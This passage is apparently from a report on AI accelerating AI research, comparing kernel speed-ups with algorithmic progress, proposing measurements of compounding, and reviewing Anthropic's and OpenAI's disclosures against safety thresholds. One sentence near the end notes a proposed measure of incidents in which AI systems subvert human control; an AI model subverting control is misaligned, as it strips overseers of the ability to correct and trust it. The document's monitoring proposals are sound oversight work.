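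METR's later finding supports the lower figures. METR attributes most of a rough doubling to AI, and it seems unlikely that staff became ten times more productive in the few months after Anthropic's estimate. But the low end of METR's range is only 1.1×, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

Training itself may set a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved by about 2.5× a year for the largest models but only 1.5× for small ones. If better algorithms mainly help larger models, an AI system with a fixed number of chips would soon have methods that it couldn't fully use. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were looking for them. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work for models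 of a fixed size.

A company could directly measure the effect of computing by giving research teams random amounts of labour and chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing allocated to them in one type of training fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models absorbed about 85% of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, which suggests that computing was scarce, but this doesn't show how much more they would have discovered with extra chips.

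### Faster code compared with better algorithms

The cost of training a model can be written as

chip-time = operations needed ÷ (chip's peak rate × share of the peak used)

A faster kernel usually performs the same calculation and raises the share of the peak that the software uses. A better training method reduces the number of operations needed to reach the same capability. Both save chip-time, and a company's budget can't tell them apart, but the share of the peak can't exceed 100%. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to match GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. (Because this counts time rather than operations, it may include some gains from faster code.)

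For larger models, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of 3× a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and of 3.5× and 10× a year for the whole development process. The table converts several kernel gains into days of progress at 3× and 10× a year.

| Gain from faster code | Days of progress at 3× a year | Days of progress at 10× a year |
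|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 1% saving for Gemini | 3 | 2 |
| A 6% rise in speed, the most that generated kernels changed ordinary language models' serving speed in one test | 19 | 9 |
| A 25% rise in training throughput for one of Meta's ads models | 74 | 35 |
| Doubling the speed of all code, from 50% of the hardware limit to 100% | 230 | 110 |

One saving like Google's each year would supply less than 1% of annual algorithmic progress. Matching a threefold annual improvement would take 109 such savings a year. Even perfect kernels would add less than eight months of progress at the slower rate, and that gain would be available only once per chip. Google may have found other savings that it hasn't published, but the hardware limit applies to those too.

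Kernels matter somewhat more than the table suggests, because each new chip needs new ones. Faster serving code also helps research directly, since it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency progress estimates it from the prices of open models, after allowing for better hardware, so the estimate probably includes some of these gains.

Speeding up only one kind of code leads to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making model serving faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while, then slow until AI also began to improve the parts it had not sped up.

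### Measurements that would show compounding

The most direct way to measure compounding would be to track the end-to-end saving for each generation of models. Before each large training run, a company could do short runs with and without the AI-written changes made since the previous generation, and publish the difference in chip-hours. Savings that grew with each generation, such as 1%, 2% and then 4%, rather than staying at 1%, would be a sign of compounding.

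Savings could also rise because the searches got larger, so the company should report the cost of each percentage point saved. If that cost fell from $10,000 in one generation to $5,000 in the next, the search system might have improved, or there might have been more easy gains to find on a new chip. Running both generations' systems on the same old program, with the same budget, would show whether the search system had improved. Anthropic's training-code test already keeps the program fixed, but Anthropic reports only the speed-ups, not what they cost.

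A third measurement is the share of research time that AI saves, preferably measured in randomised trials, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. It should account for the time spent checking AI's work and waiting for experiments.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes the first two measurements, but both report parts of the third. Tadepalli describes an Anthropic study that divides its model research into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each. The study comes close to what is needed, but Anthropic published only the totals. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

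OpenAI publishes more about how its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, though OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown. Over the previous six months, people had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

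These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster each model arrives as a result. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for more useful data, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on the cost of running agents, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

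Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a similar list of measures, which also covers how researchers spend their time and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. They recommend that companies and independent organisations track these measures with government support. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such measures lag behind events, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values would trigger limits on automation. But Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for the overall pace of progress.

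Anthropic's reporting on that threshold shows the weakness of voluntary disclosure. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that it had plausibly passed that mark, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

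OpenAI argues that AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It said in September 2026 that it would keep publishing even without such a requirement.
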